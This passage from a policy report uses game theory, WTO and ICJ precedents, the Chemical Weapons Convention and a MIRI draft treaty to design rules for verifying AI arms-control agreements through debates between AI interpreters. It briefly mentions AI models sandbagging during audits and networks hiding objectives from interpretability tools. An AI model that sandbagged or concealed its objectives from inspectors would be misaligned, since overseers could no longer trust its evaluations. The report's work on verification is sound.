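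If the default verdict is compliance, the state loses 20 only in the 5 per cent of debates where the judge finds the violation, so its payoff is 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 8. If the default is violation, it loses 20 in 95 per cent of debates, so its payoff is 10 − 1 − 0.95 × 20 = −10.

Under a compliance default, then, a violator who spends 1 on obfuscation turns an expected loss into an expected gain. Obfuscation would still be worthwhile if the violator had to spend 8. Its effectiveness matters more. If the judge still found 45 per cent of obfuscated violations, the violator would only break even, and the compliance default would be much safer.

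### Why an accuser would obstruct

Next, suppose the network complies and, for simplicity, that the judge never wrongly finds a violation, but 20 per cent of honest debates about compliant networks end unresolved. The inspecting state can spend 1 on obstruction, perhaps by having its interpreter dispute every step. This raises the unresolved share to 80 per cent.

If a verdict of violation is worth 5 to the inspecting state and unresolved debates default to that verdict, the state gains an extra 0.6 × 5, or 3, by obstructing. It also loses 1 by obstructing, so its net gain is 2. Under a compliance default, it would gain nothing and still lose the 1.

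A strict default can push an honest state towards the violation it is meant to deter. The compliant state's expected loss under the violation default rises from 4 to 16, so it would do better to break the agreement. Even if a violation verdict were certain, it would get 10 − 20 = −10, provided the penalty doesn't take away what it gained.

### Between the two defaults

Let *u* be the inspected state's loss from an unresolved debate, and *w* the inspecting state's gain. Both are 0 under a compliance default, while under a violation default *u* is 20 and *w* is 5. But states can also agree on specific consequences for unresolved debates and choose the two values separately.

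A violator who obfuscates now expects 8 − 0.9*u*, which is negative if *u* is more than 8/0.9, or about 8.9. The inspecting state gains 0.6*w* − 1 from obstruction, which is negative if *w* is less than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. So to deter both, an unresolved finding must lower the inspected state's payoff by more than about 8.9 but raise the inspecting state's by less than about 1.7.

The figure of 8.9 is only a minimum, because it is based on a payoff of zero for complying. But a compliant state also ends up in some unresolved debates and loses 0.2*u* on average. Complying is the better choice only if 8 − 0.9*u* is less than −0.2*u*, which requires *u* to be more than 8/0.7, or about 11.4. The table shows the inspected state's payoffs with *u* at 12.

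| What happens | Compliance default (*u* = 0) | Middle rule (*u* = 12) | Violation default (*u* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It violates without obfuscating | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| It violates and obfuscates | 8 | −2.8 | −10 |
| It complies and its rival is honest | 0 | −2.4 | −4 |
| It complies and its rival obstructs | 0 | −9.6 | −16 |

Complying is the best choice under the middle rule as long as the rival is honest, but under the violation default it is no better than violating openly.

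Obstruction also makes the middle rule unworkable. If 80 per cent of debates about compliant networks end unresolved, against 90 per cent for an obfuscating violator, the judge can barely tell the two apart. The penalty for an unresolved debate would have to reach 8/0.1, or 80, to make complying the better choice, four times the penalty for a proven violation.

### Who benefits from the penalty

Paying the accuser when a debate ends unresolved gives it more reason to obstruct. If the inspected state paid its rival 12 after each unresolved debate, the rival would net 0.6 × 12 − 1 = 6.2 from obstruction, compared with 2 under the violation default. The payment should go elsewhere, such as to a fund neither state controls, or the inspected state could pay for further inspections by a neutral body.

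Even then, a rival may gain just because the other state is worse off. In the example, the inspected state loses 20 from a violation verdict, and the inspecting state gains a quarter of that. At the same ratio, a penalty of 12 gives the inspecting state 3, and obstruction still nets 0.8. A hold on deployment is especially open to this abuse because the inspecting state can use every month that the network stays off to catch up or move ahead.

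One answer is to charge the inspecting state a fee for an unresolved debate as well. A fee of 1.5 would reduce the value of that outcome to the state from 3 to 1.5, just enough that obstruction would leave it worse off on average. A much larger fee would be dangerous, because a violator could then obfuscate partly to impose the fee on an honest accuser. It might also discourage worthwhile accusations.

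### When a compliant state would leave

With *u* at 12, an honest, compliant state loses an average of 2.4 per debate. It will stay in the agreement only if the benefits, mainly the restraint on its rival, are worth more than that. If the agreement is worth 3 per debate, the state stays while its rival is honest but leaves once it expects obstruction, because it would then lose 9.6. Under the violation default, it would leave in either case.

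A penalty must be at least 11.4 to deter the violator, and at that level the compliant state loses about 2.3 per debate. If the agreement is worth less than that to the compliant state, any penalty large enough to deter violations will also drive it out of the agreement.

The penalty needed for unresolved debates depends heavily on how often honest debates are resolved. In the invented example used earlier for the threshold formula, 49 per cent of debates about compliant networks ended unresolved. The penalty would then have to be at least 19.5, almost as much as for a proven violation, and the compliant state would lose about 9.6 per debate on average. If better records and clearer arguments cut the unresolved share to 5 per cent, a penalty of 9.4 would be enough, and the average loss would fall to about 0.5. An honest state therefore gains far more from making compliance easier to show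 than from negotiating over the penalty.

### Paying advocates for a stalemate

The economics of advocacy gives another reason not to reward an accuser for doubt. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can make sense to rely on two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the 1999 model.

A decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Evidence for A and evidence for B cancel each other out, so finding both leads to the same decision as finding neither. The decision maker can base pay only on the final decision, not on effort or evidence. A lone investigator who has found evidence for A therefore has little reason to look for evidence for B. Two advocates, each paid for a different result, don't have this problem.

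The cheapest contract in the basic model pays an advocate for winning and nothing for the status quo. Suppose searching costs 1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and an advocate wins only if it finds evidence and its opponent does not. Searching is then worthwhile only if a win pays at least 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.8. If the advocate also received 4 whenever the status quo survived, it would need about 7 for a win, because it could collect the 4 in 70 per cent of cases without searching. An inspecting state that profits from unresolved debates would similarly have less reason to look for real proof.

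Beniers and colleagues point out that when evidence turns up at different times, an advocate whose opponent has already found evidence can at best restore the status quo, and won't try unless it is rewarded for that outcome. The same could happen in a verification debate. If the inspected state has produced strong evidence of compliance, the most useful thing its rival can do is test that evidence. A successful challenge may leave the debate unresolved without proving a violation, and a rival that gets nothing for an unresolved debate may not bother.

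Their solution is to have the advocates search in turn and to base the second advocate's reward on what the first found. With the same numbers, the second advocate would get 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for restoring the status quo if the first had found evidence, but nothing for a status quo outcome if the first had found none.

An AI agreement could copy this by having the inspected state present its evidence first. If the debate ended unresolved, the inspecting state would recover its costs only if it had rebutted a specific piece of evidence with a test the judge's technicians could repeat. The main disadvantage is that taking turns is slower. The model also assumes that advocates can't forge or conceal evidence, which excludes most of what a hostile state might do. It therefore supports the general idea but not any particular payment.

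### Compliant states that want to be doubted

So far, this report has assumed that a compliant state wants the judge to clear it, but some states would rather keep their rivals uncertain. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can try to build advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The small power can refuse inspections, which are always accurate in this model.

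The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power seems to be unarmed. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the chances are 50 per cent for a dove, 10 per cent for a hawk and 40 per cent for an opportunist. The chance of an attack is then 50 per cent if inspections show that the small power is unarmed, and 10 per cent if they show that it is armed. Openness therefore gives the small power a strong reason to arm.

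If the small power refuses inspections, the big power can't see whether it is armed, so arming doesn't reduce the chance of an attack. Weapons would still help in a war, but the small power has less reason to pay for them. The doubt alone protects it from some opportunists, an effect known as "deterrence by doubt".

Accepting doubt about whether the small power is armed can leave even the big power better off, because the small power is then less likely to arm. This holds only when the cost of weapons falls in a middle range. If weapons are very cheap, the small power builds them anyway. If they are so expensive that it wouldn't build them even with inspectors watching, the big power gains nothing by accepting doubt. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack an armed state that they would have left alone had they known it was armed.

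An armed state may also want to keep others in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström mention a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that ambiguity protected his country, because the United States might act against it if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons. A judge therefore can't tell from a state's secrecy whether it is hiding weapons or hiding that it has none.

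Iraq may have been an unarmed state that bluffed. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Friend, writing in 2003 before most of the evidence was available, treated the bluff as a hypothesis.

The same motive could appear in a debate over a neural network. If a state's AI is weaker than its rival believes, the state might obfuscate to protect its reputation. Suppose it values an unresolved debate at 3, and spending 1 on obfuscation raises the chance of one from 20 to 90 per cent. Under a compliance default, obfuscating gains the state a net 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1. A penalty of 12 for an unresolved debate would deter it unless it valued that outcome at more than about 13.4.

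A state that fears an attack might well value doubt that highly. Friend observed after the Iraq war that countries under suspicion may refuse very intrusive inspections if they expect the United States to attack no matter what they prove. Raising the penalty for unresolved debates would do little about such a state, so the agreement would have to make clearance safer. That is hard because the big power in the model can't commit to leaving an unarmed state alone, which makes inspections dangerous to the small power.

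Two AI rivals would be more evenly matched than the states in this model, and their inspectors would be far from perfect. The model is still a reason not to assume that only violators want confusion.

### Opponents who use real uncertainty

A government may want an agreement it signed to work while others in the same country don't. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* examines this problem in the nuclear test ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administrations. Daley uses her history to show that people can exploit an uncertainty they didn't invent.

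The debate over decoupling, a way of muffling a nuclear test that the United States has accused China of using, is an example. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume the best conditions for cheating and argue that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters could stress how hard decoupling was to carry out and what would happen to a country caught doing it.

*Politics of verification* describes exaggeration on both sides of the arms control debate. Some advocates claimed that cheating was virtually impossible because American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents produced long lists of violations and frightening scenarios of future ones. Almost all the relevant information was secret, so the public had few facts to judge either side by. Evidence about a military neural network would probably be just as secret.

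The game above leaves out these domestic opponents. If they want the agreement to collapse, an unresolved debate may be worth far more to them than 1.7, and a fee charged to their government won't deter them. They may even welcome the fee as another argument for leaving. A penalty large enough to deter a violator also gives opponents in the inspected state a grievance, because the state has to pay although nobody has proved it did anything wrong.

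Daley suggests testing the doubts themselves. Specialists would try to evade the monitoring under assumptions both states had agreed on beforehand. They would disclose their funding, report their uncertainty and let independent teams repeat the work. Where the details were too sensitive to publish, a trusted panel could keep the methods secret and release the conclusions. In an AI debate, anyone who claimed that a network might hide an objective from every known tool would first have to show how often such hiding worked on test networks.

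That would make an objection harder to reuse. But a new method of hiding an objective may exist before anyone can demonstrate it, and a rule that ignored every untested doubt would help a violator who had found such a method. An untested doubt could reasonably justify paying for an experiment, while the consequences of an unresolved debate stayed the same until the results came in.

### When each state inspects the other

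In the agreement this kind of debate is meant for, each state is both inspector and inspected. The game suggests that a state might still misuse the rules, even though its rival could turn them against it.

Suppose two compliant states each inspect the other once, and an unresolved debate is ruled a violation by default. Each state loses 20 if the debate about its own network ends unresolved and gains 5 if the debate about its rival's does. The table gives one state's total payoff.

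| | Its rival is honest | Its rival obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| The state is honest | −3 | −15 |
| The state obstructs | −1 | −13 |

Each state gains 2 by obstructing, whatever its rival does. But if both obstruct, both end up at −13, when they could have had −3. The compliance default creates a similar problem with obfuscation. Each state gains 8 by violating and obfuscating, whatever its rival does. If a rival's secret network lowers a state's payoff by 12, two violators each end up at −4, when they could have had 0 by complying.

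If the states expect many more debates, the threat of retaliation may keep them honest. Obstructing once gains 2, but if the rival then obstructs as well, each later round leaves both states 10 worse off than mutual honesty would. But a state has to recognise obstruction to retaliate against it, and 20 per cent of honest debates end unresolved anyway. Over five rounds of two debates each, the chance that honest states have no unresolved debate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If either state retaliated after every unresolved debate, a cycle of retaliation would probably start by accident.

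Under the middle rule, with *u* at 12 and *w* at 1.5, neither trap exists and the threat of retaliation isn't needed. But the penalties must still go to someone other than the rival. If each state paid the other and both debates ended unresolved, the payments would cancel out, so two governments that both wanted to violate could tolerate each other's obfuscation at no cost.

Reciprocity helps when the rules are drafted, because a government that wants a harsh penalty for its rival has to accept the same penalty itself. This works best when the two states face similar risks. If 10 per cent of honest debates about one state's networks end unresolved and 40 per cent of those about the other's, then under a penalty of 12 the first state loses an average of 1.2 per honest debate and the second loses 4.8. That penalty is also too low to deter the second state, which would take a penalty of 16.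 The state with more easily explained networks will tend to favour strict rules, and its rival may suspect that it wants them for this advantage.

### The determined cheater

Some sceptics think no choice of default can save such an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. They cite the Soviet record on nuclear treaties and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and failed to punish. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a wider study, devotes a chapter to the American assumption that states will comply or can be persuaded to.

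The game supports the case against lenient rules, since a state willing to obfuscate gains 8 by violating under a compliance default. But a rival can exploit a strict rule too, by obstructing when it inspects others. A state that cheats on its own obligations would presumably be willing to do this, and the United States could then repeatedly lose debates over networks that complied.

Friend drew a similar lesson from Iraq, where national intelligence agencies made the mistaken accusations. Sceptics had long warned of the opposite error, that weak inspections would clear guilty states. Later measurements also removed the support for charges that the Soviet Union had committed large violations of the 150-kiloton limit.

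A harder problem in the Versailles example is whether anyone will impose the penalty. If the states enforce only half of all violation verdicts, a violator who does not obfuscate expects to lose 7 instead of 14, for a net gain of 3. The states must enforce more than about 71 per cent of these verdicts before open cheating has no expected gain. The default verdict does not affect this threshold, because open cheating in the example never produces an unresolved debate.

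It therefore helps if the inspecting state can impose the penalty without its rival's cooperation, as it could with the limited suspension of market access suggested earlier. Closing a market also usually hurts the state that closes it, which gives the inspecting state less reason to obstruct the debate. But the closure would have to hurt the inspected state much more, and two large economies may not be able to arrange that.

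A state that wants the forbidden network badly enough will not be deterred anyway. If violating is worth 15 instead of 10, the state still gains 1 overall, even if it doesn't obfuscate and every verdict is enforced. Only better detection or a larger penalty for proven violations would change that. Dodge and Hochberg would instead restrict China's access to chips and other technology and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible. That avoids relying on Chinese promises but leaves China free to build whatever it can with the technology it has.

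The usual reply to sceptics is that verification doesn't have to catch everything. Under the Baker-Nitze test, an American standard described by New Paradigms Forum, verification is good enough if a country could detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. When each superpower had 30,000 warheads, inspectors could miss many of them without upsetting the military balance. According to the same source, the margin for error is much smaller when trying to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons. A ban on networks that can shut down a country's electricity grid looks more like the second case, because one missed network could be enough to cause a shutdown.

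## Rules that make withholding evidence costly

A penalty for unresolved debates harms honest states less when few of their debates end unresolved. States can make unresolved debates rarer by agreeing that each must produce certain evidence, such as training records or supervised access to the network, and by penalizing any state that refuses.

### What a duty to produce evidence changes

In the invented example used earlier for the standard of proof, one network in ten violates the agreement, and 49 per cent of debates about compliant networks end unresolved. Suppose new duties to produce evidence cut this share to 9 per cent and raise the share of compliant networks the judge clears from 50 to 90 per cent, without changing the results for violating networks.

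| | Violation found | Unresolved | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violating networks | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 900 compliant networks, without the duties | 9 | 441 | 450 |
| 900 compliant networks, with the duties | 9 | 81 | 810 |

The duties raise the share of unresolved debates that concern violating networks from about 13 per cent (65 of 506) to about 45 per cent (65 of 146). An unresolved debate is then a serious reason for suspicion, although the network is still slightly more likely to comply than not.

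This also changes which default does less harm. Treating unresolved debates as violations now makes sense if a missed violation is at least 1.25 times as bad as a false accusation, whereas before it had to be at least 6.8 times as bad. In the previous section's game, the smallest penalty that makes complying the better choice falls from 19.5 to about 9.9, and a compliant state's average loss per debate falls from 9.6 to about 0.9.

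All these figures assume that compliant states can explain their own networks once they open their records. This may not be true, because a duty to produce evidence can only make a state hand over what it has, and nobody may have found an explanation. If a third of the compliant networks stayed as hard to explain as before, 201 would end up unresolved instead of 81, and the chance of a violation in an unresolved case would be 24 per cent. If the judge knew that a particular network was one of the hard ones, the chance would still be only 13 per cent.

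The results for violating networks might change too. Suppose the records help the judge find 35 more violations, leaving only 30 violating networks unresolved. The chance of a violation in an unresolved case then falls from 45 to 27 per cent, even though the agreement is working better. That percentage is a poor measure of how many networks the judge gets right, which is what matters.

### Inferences from a refusal

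When a party refuses to produce evidence it controls, a judge may conclude that the evidence would have hurt its case. This is called an adverse inference, and it is weaker the more often innocent parties would also refuse.

Suppose violating states would withhold the records of the last stage of training 80 per cent of the time, and compliant states 40 per cent of the time, because the records also contain military secrets. If one network in ten violates the agreement, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. Now suppose the agreement includes a safe way to show the records, so that only 5 per cent of compliant states refuse, while violating states refuse as often as before. A refusal then raises the chance to 64 per cent. Protecting secrets makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation because it removes the main innocent reason to refuse.

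The WTO's Appellate Body argued strongly for adverse inferences in *Canada — Aircraft* (1999). Brazil had accused Canada of subsidising its regional aircraft industry, partly through loans from a government export lender. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms of one aircraft deal. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate.

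The Appellate Body rejected both reasons. A government can't decide for itself whether its opponent has made a case. Canada had itself asked for special secrecy rules, and the panel had adopted its proposal with one change. The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information, since otherwise they could stop the panel from finding the facts. It added that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal, as a reasonable conclusion from the facts rather than as a punishment.

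Even so, neither the panel nor the Appellate Body drew an inference against Canada for refusing the request. The panel decided it had too little basis for one, because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than the market offered. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it did not think the panel had made a legal error or abused its discretion. It left the finding of "not proven" in place, so Canada won the point even though its refusal had breached its duty.

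In 2007, a WTO panel drew an inference against Turkey for withholding evidence in a dispute over its limits on rice imports. Turkey claimed to have approved nearly all applications for import certificates but refused to hand over the certificates, even redacted. It offered to show some of them to the panel but not to the United States, which had brought the complaint. The panel refused because its rules barred private communication with one side. By then the United States had produced rejection letters and official recommendations to suspend approvals, so the inference added to existing evidence.

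The International Court of Justice (ICJ) was more cautious in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (ICJ, 2007). Serbia had supplied records of its Supreme Defence Council but blacked out passages it said were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to demand unedited copies and argued that Serbia's refusal to provide them should shift part of the burden of proof to Serbia, especially on whether Serbia was responsible for the acts of those who carried out the killings.

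The Court did neither. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, much of it from the international tribunal trying individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. It said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. The Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it.

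In an opinion published with the judgment, one ICJ judge objected that the Court should have required the unedited documents or allowed freer use of inference, as it had in the Corfu Channel case. Analysts quoted in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007) thought the missing records had seriously affected the outcome, though nobody could be sure without reading the blacked-out passages. But the Court's reason for not asking for the unedited documents is weak, because plenty of evidence about the killings cannot replace a record of what the leaders in Belgrade discussed. A judge trying to establish why a state trained a network in a certain way would also need internal records.

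The two institutions differed more in the duties they recognised than in their results. The WTO requires governments to answer requests for information, while the ICJ chose not to make the request. Both let judges decide whether to draw an adverse inference, so a state has little idea what will happen if it refuses. The WTO's agreement on subsidies is firmer in one kind of case. Under it, panels "should draw adverse inferences" from a failure to cooperate, after taking advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to meet them.

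An AI agreement could go further and require the judge to draw an inference against a state that has a specific record the judge requested and has refused a safe way of showing it. The inference should cover only what the record would probably have shown. If a state withholds the records of its last stage of training, the judge might infer that this stage included material on attacking electricity grids. The inspecting state would still need other evidence to show whether the network learned an objective from that material.

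### Records that no longer exist

A state can't hand over a record it has deleted, and it may have had an innocent reason for deleting it. Training a large network produces many intermediate copies of it, called checkpoints, and developers often delete most of them to save storage.

In American federal civil courts, the penalty for losing electronic evidence depends on intent. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has covered electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit, lost by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order whatever is needed to make up for the harm, but no more. It can go further, by presuming that the records were unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them and was not just grossly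 careless.

For a neural network, the milder response might be extra testing, or permission to retrain a copy from the last surviving checkpoint. The harsher one would be an adverse inference. But a judge between two rival governments probably could not order a state to produce emails or make its employees testify about why they deleted something, as an American court can with a company. The agreement could partly solve this problem by listing, before training starts, the records each state must keep. Deleting a listed record after the rival has requested it would then count as deliberate unless the state could show it was an accident.

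A judge can draw the wrong conclusion even when a party destroys evidence deliberately. Iraq secretly and deliberately destroyed evidence in 1991, but a judge who inferred from this that it still had the weapons would have been wrong. Punishing the destruction of records as a separate breach is therefore safer than treating it as proof of the other side's allegations.

### Shielding secrets during an inspection

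Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which covers short-notice challenge inspections, has the most detailed rules on how a state can protect secrets without defeating an inspection. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see and do inside the site.

The inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular listed chemicals. It can also let the inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. But whenever it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern another way, such as by partly uncovering an object or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A state may not use these protections to hide a violation.

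The rules also limit what a state can gain by stalling. If it objects to the boundary that the inspectors request, it can propose another one, and its proposal applies automatically if negotiations fail after 72 hours. The new boundary must include the whole of the area originally requested, so the state cannot use this default to exclude any of that area. It must let inspectors into the area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, even without agreement on a boundary. In the meantime, the inspectors watch the exits and can search vehicles that leave, with some exceptions.

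Two states could adapt most of this to a neural network. The inspecting state could send a test program that both sides had read, instead of copying the weights. The program would run on the inspected state's machines and report only whether the network did something forbidden in an agreed scenario, much as the chemical analysis reports only whether a listed substance is present. The judge's technicians would have to confirm that the right network was running, since a state could otherwise substitute a harmless one. While the two sides argued about access, monitors could do the equivalent of watching the exits by recording every attempt to copy the weights off the machines.

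Random selection is much less useful for inspecting a network than for inspecting its training data, because a forbidden behaviour may depend on many components of the network that each look harmless. Suppose a state divides its training data into 100 sealed parts and lets the inspectors open any 20. If 5 of the parts contain forbidden material, the inspectors have a 68 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If only 1 part does, the chance is 20 per cent.

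Nobody has put these rules to a real test, and "every reasonable effort" is a vague standard. A state that covers a machine and offers a poor alternative can always say it tried. An AI agreement could list acceptable alternatives for each kind of record in advance, so that the judge only has to decide whether the state offered one of them.

### Requests made in bad faith

The inspecting state could also abuse a duty to produce evidence. It could demand records to learn its rival's methods, or make repeated accusations to keep a compliant network switched off.

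The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to prevent abusive inspection requests before and after an inspection. A state requesting an inspection must say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its concern. It must also refrain from unfounded requests, and the Executive Council can vote to stop an abusive one. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request it. If so, the Council must examine whether that state should pay some of the costs.

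The cost of an inspection would hardly deter a great power. In the previous section's game, a rival gained from obstruction because its opponent lost the use of a network, and paying for the inspectors' travel and lodging would not cancel that gain. The test in the Convention is rightly whether the state abused the process, rather than whether its suspicion turned out to be correct. A state that requests an inspection on good grounds has done what it should under the agreement, even if it turns out to be wrong. If it had to pay every time an inspection found nothing, it would stop requesting inspections.

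### A draft treaty whose defaults conflict

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have drafted a detailed AI treaty. They believe artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. A version with commentary, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

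The draft bans anyone from training a network with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. A state must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency before it starts, and smaller runs need no approval.

The draft has no debates between AI systems, but questions that nobody can answer often come up in it. The table shows what happens in each case.

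| Article | What nobody has established | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| II | The purpose of unauthorised training that breaks the limits | The purpose counts as building superintelligence |
| IV | Whether a proposed run is acceptable, because the agency's staff could not see enough of the data | The agency may refuse the run |
| IV | Whether a proposed run is acceptable, because the agency has not replied within 30 days | The run may go ahead |
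| V | Whether a broken chip still works | It counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction |
| VII | Whether chips are doing something forbidden | The owner must switch them off |
| X | Whether a suspected site needs an inspection, because a majority of the council has not voted for one | No inspection |
| XI | Whether a state broke the treaty | The draft doesn't say |

Article II cleverly avoids the difficulty of reading an objective from a network's weights. The agency has to show that a state carried out a large training run without permission, and the motive is then presumed under the treaty. This would work for any agreement that can attach a forbidden purpose to something countable. But the draft gives the state no chance to prove that it had a different purpose, so a run that went slightly over the limit by mistake would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

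Article V requires international supervision whenever a state destroys AI chips, and the agency then issues a certificate. Iraq lacked this kind of proof. If an AI agreement required the same procedure for deleting a network, a state could later show that it had deleted the copies it had declared.

The two rules in Article IV favor opposite sides, with good reason, since each puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it. The state bears the consequences of the delay if the agency can't decide because the state withheld data, but gets its approval if the agency has not done its work. The draft weakens the second rule by letting the agency extend the 30 days as often as it likes by giving notice. A state can appeal against an excessive delay, but an agency that wanted to avoid a decision could keep a run waiting for a long time.

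Articles IV and VII could conflict. Under Article IV, a state may start its training run if the agency doesn't reply to its application within 30 days. But if the agency then concludes that its monitoring can't show what the state's chips are doing, the state must switch them off under Article VII, despite the default approval. The draft has no rule for which article takes priority. Giving priority to Article VII, the stricter one, fits the drafters' beliefs better, because even a small doubt justifies stopping if a missed violation might kill everyone.

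By that standard, Articles X and XI are surprisingly lenient. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council can then investigate and, if it finds a violation, require extra monitoring or call for sanctions. If the council can't decide, the complaint has no consequences. An inspection needs a majority vote, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but the draft has no rule for what happens if the accused state rejects everyone on them.

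The web draft's council has 15 members, but in the version by Scher and colleagues it starts with only two, the United States and China. If the same majority rule applied there, each country could block any inspection of itself.

Article XII, by contrast, lets a single state take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, when there is "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The action has to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but the council reviews it only afterwards. Because Article II already supplies the motive, credible evidence of an unauthorised run might be enough to meet the evidence requirement. If the council couldn't resolve a dispute, there would therefore be no formal consequence under Article XI, but the accuser could still claim a right under Article XII to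 bomb the site.

This gap is dangerous for both sides. A state that expects the council to deadlock has a reason to act alone, and the draft gives the accused state no procedure for clearing its name. A temporary shutdown of the disputed chips, with a date for review, would give the accuser some protection and the accused a chance to clear its name. The drafters already use a shutdown in Article VII, so they would only have to extend it to disputes under Article XI.

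### A checklist of duties for a debate

Nobody has tried to enforce duties like these in a debate between AI interpreters. The list below is a proposal based on the problems described so far.

| Duty | Who must meet it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreed training records | The inspected state | An adverse inference if it withholds them, a separate breach if it destroys them on purpose, and extra tests if it loses them by accident |
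| Give a stable argument, or admit that none is available | Whichever state makes the claim | The claim fails, but nobody infers bad faith |
| Work within an equal computing budget when testing the network | Both states | The judge disregards results obtained outside the budget |
| Meet time limits | Both states and the judge | A late state loses the point in question, and a late judge triggers the default verdict |
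| Pay a deposit for each challenge | The state making the challenge | The deposit goes to a neutral fund if the challenge is baseless |

A state can make its training records more credible by giving the judge a digital fingerprint of each one as training proceeds. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. The judge can store the fingerprints without learning what the files contain. If the state later produces a file, the judge can check that it hasn't changed since the state submitted its fingerprint. This doesn't prove that the file was originally true or complete. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors also rerun declared work on their own machines to see whether they get the declared result.

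Failing in the duty to give a stable argument should have the mildest consequence, because a compliant state may not have a stable argument to give. A claim that every component of a network is clean is fragile even when it is true. If the judge punished states for failing to find a better argument, honest states with complicated networks would suffer most. Handing over records is a fairer test of cooperation, because a state can do so even if it doesn't understand them.

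Equal computing budgets won't make the two sides' tasks equally hard. Suppose the inspected state's interpreter makes 5,000 claims, and testing each one takes an hour on the judge's machines. If each side has 1,000 hours, the rival can test only a fifth of the claims. The agreement could require a state that exceeds a fixed number of claims to give its rival some of its own hours for testing the extra ones. Long arguments would still be possible, but a state that hid a false claim among many others would lose computing time. The budgets can cover only work on the inspected network, because neither state can see how much computing its rival uses at home to prepare.

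Each state should have its own clock, as in chess, so that an inspected state can't use up its rival's time by delaying access. The limits shouldn't be too short. The auditors in the sandbagging game probably missed one of the two sandbagging models because they had too little time. A state that misses a deadline should therefore lose only the point it was late on, and the judge could extend the debate if both sides were working and needed longer.

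The deposit discourages baseless challenges without requiring the judge to assess motives. A challenging state would have to name a component or behaviour and describe an experiment, and it would get its deposit back if the judge's technicians obtained the predicted result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deposit is returned for 60 per cent of honest challenges and 5 per cent of baseless ones, and that the delay from a baseless challenge is worth 1 to the state that makes it. With a deposit of 1.1, a baseless challenge would cost that state slightly more than 1 on average, which is more than the delay is worth. An honest challenger would lose 0.44 on average, a small loss if it suspects a real violation.

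Money may mean little to a large state, so the deposit could instead be a share of the state's remaining time with the network. A state that wasted its challenges would then have less time to investigate anything it really suspected.
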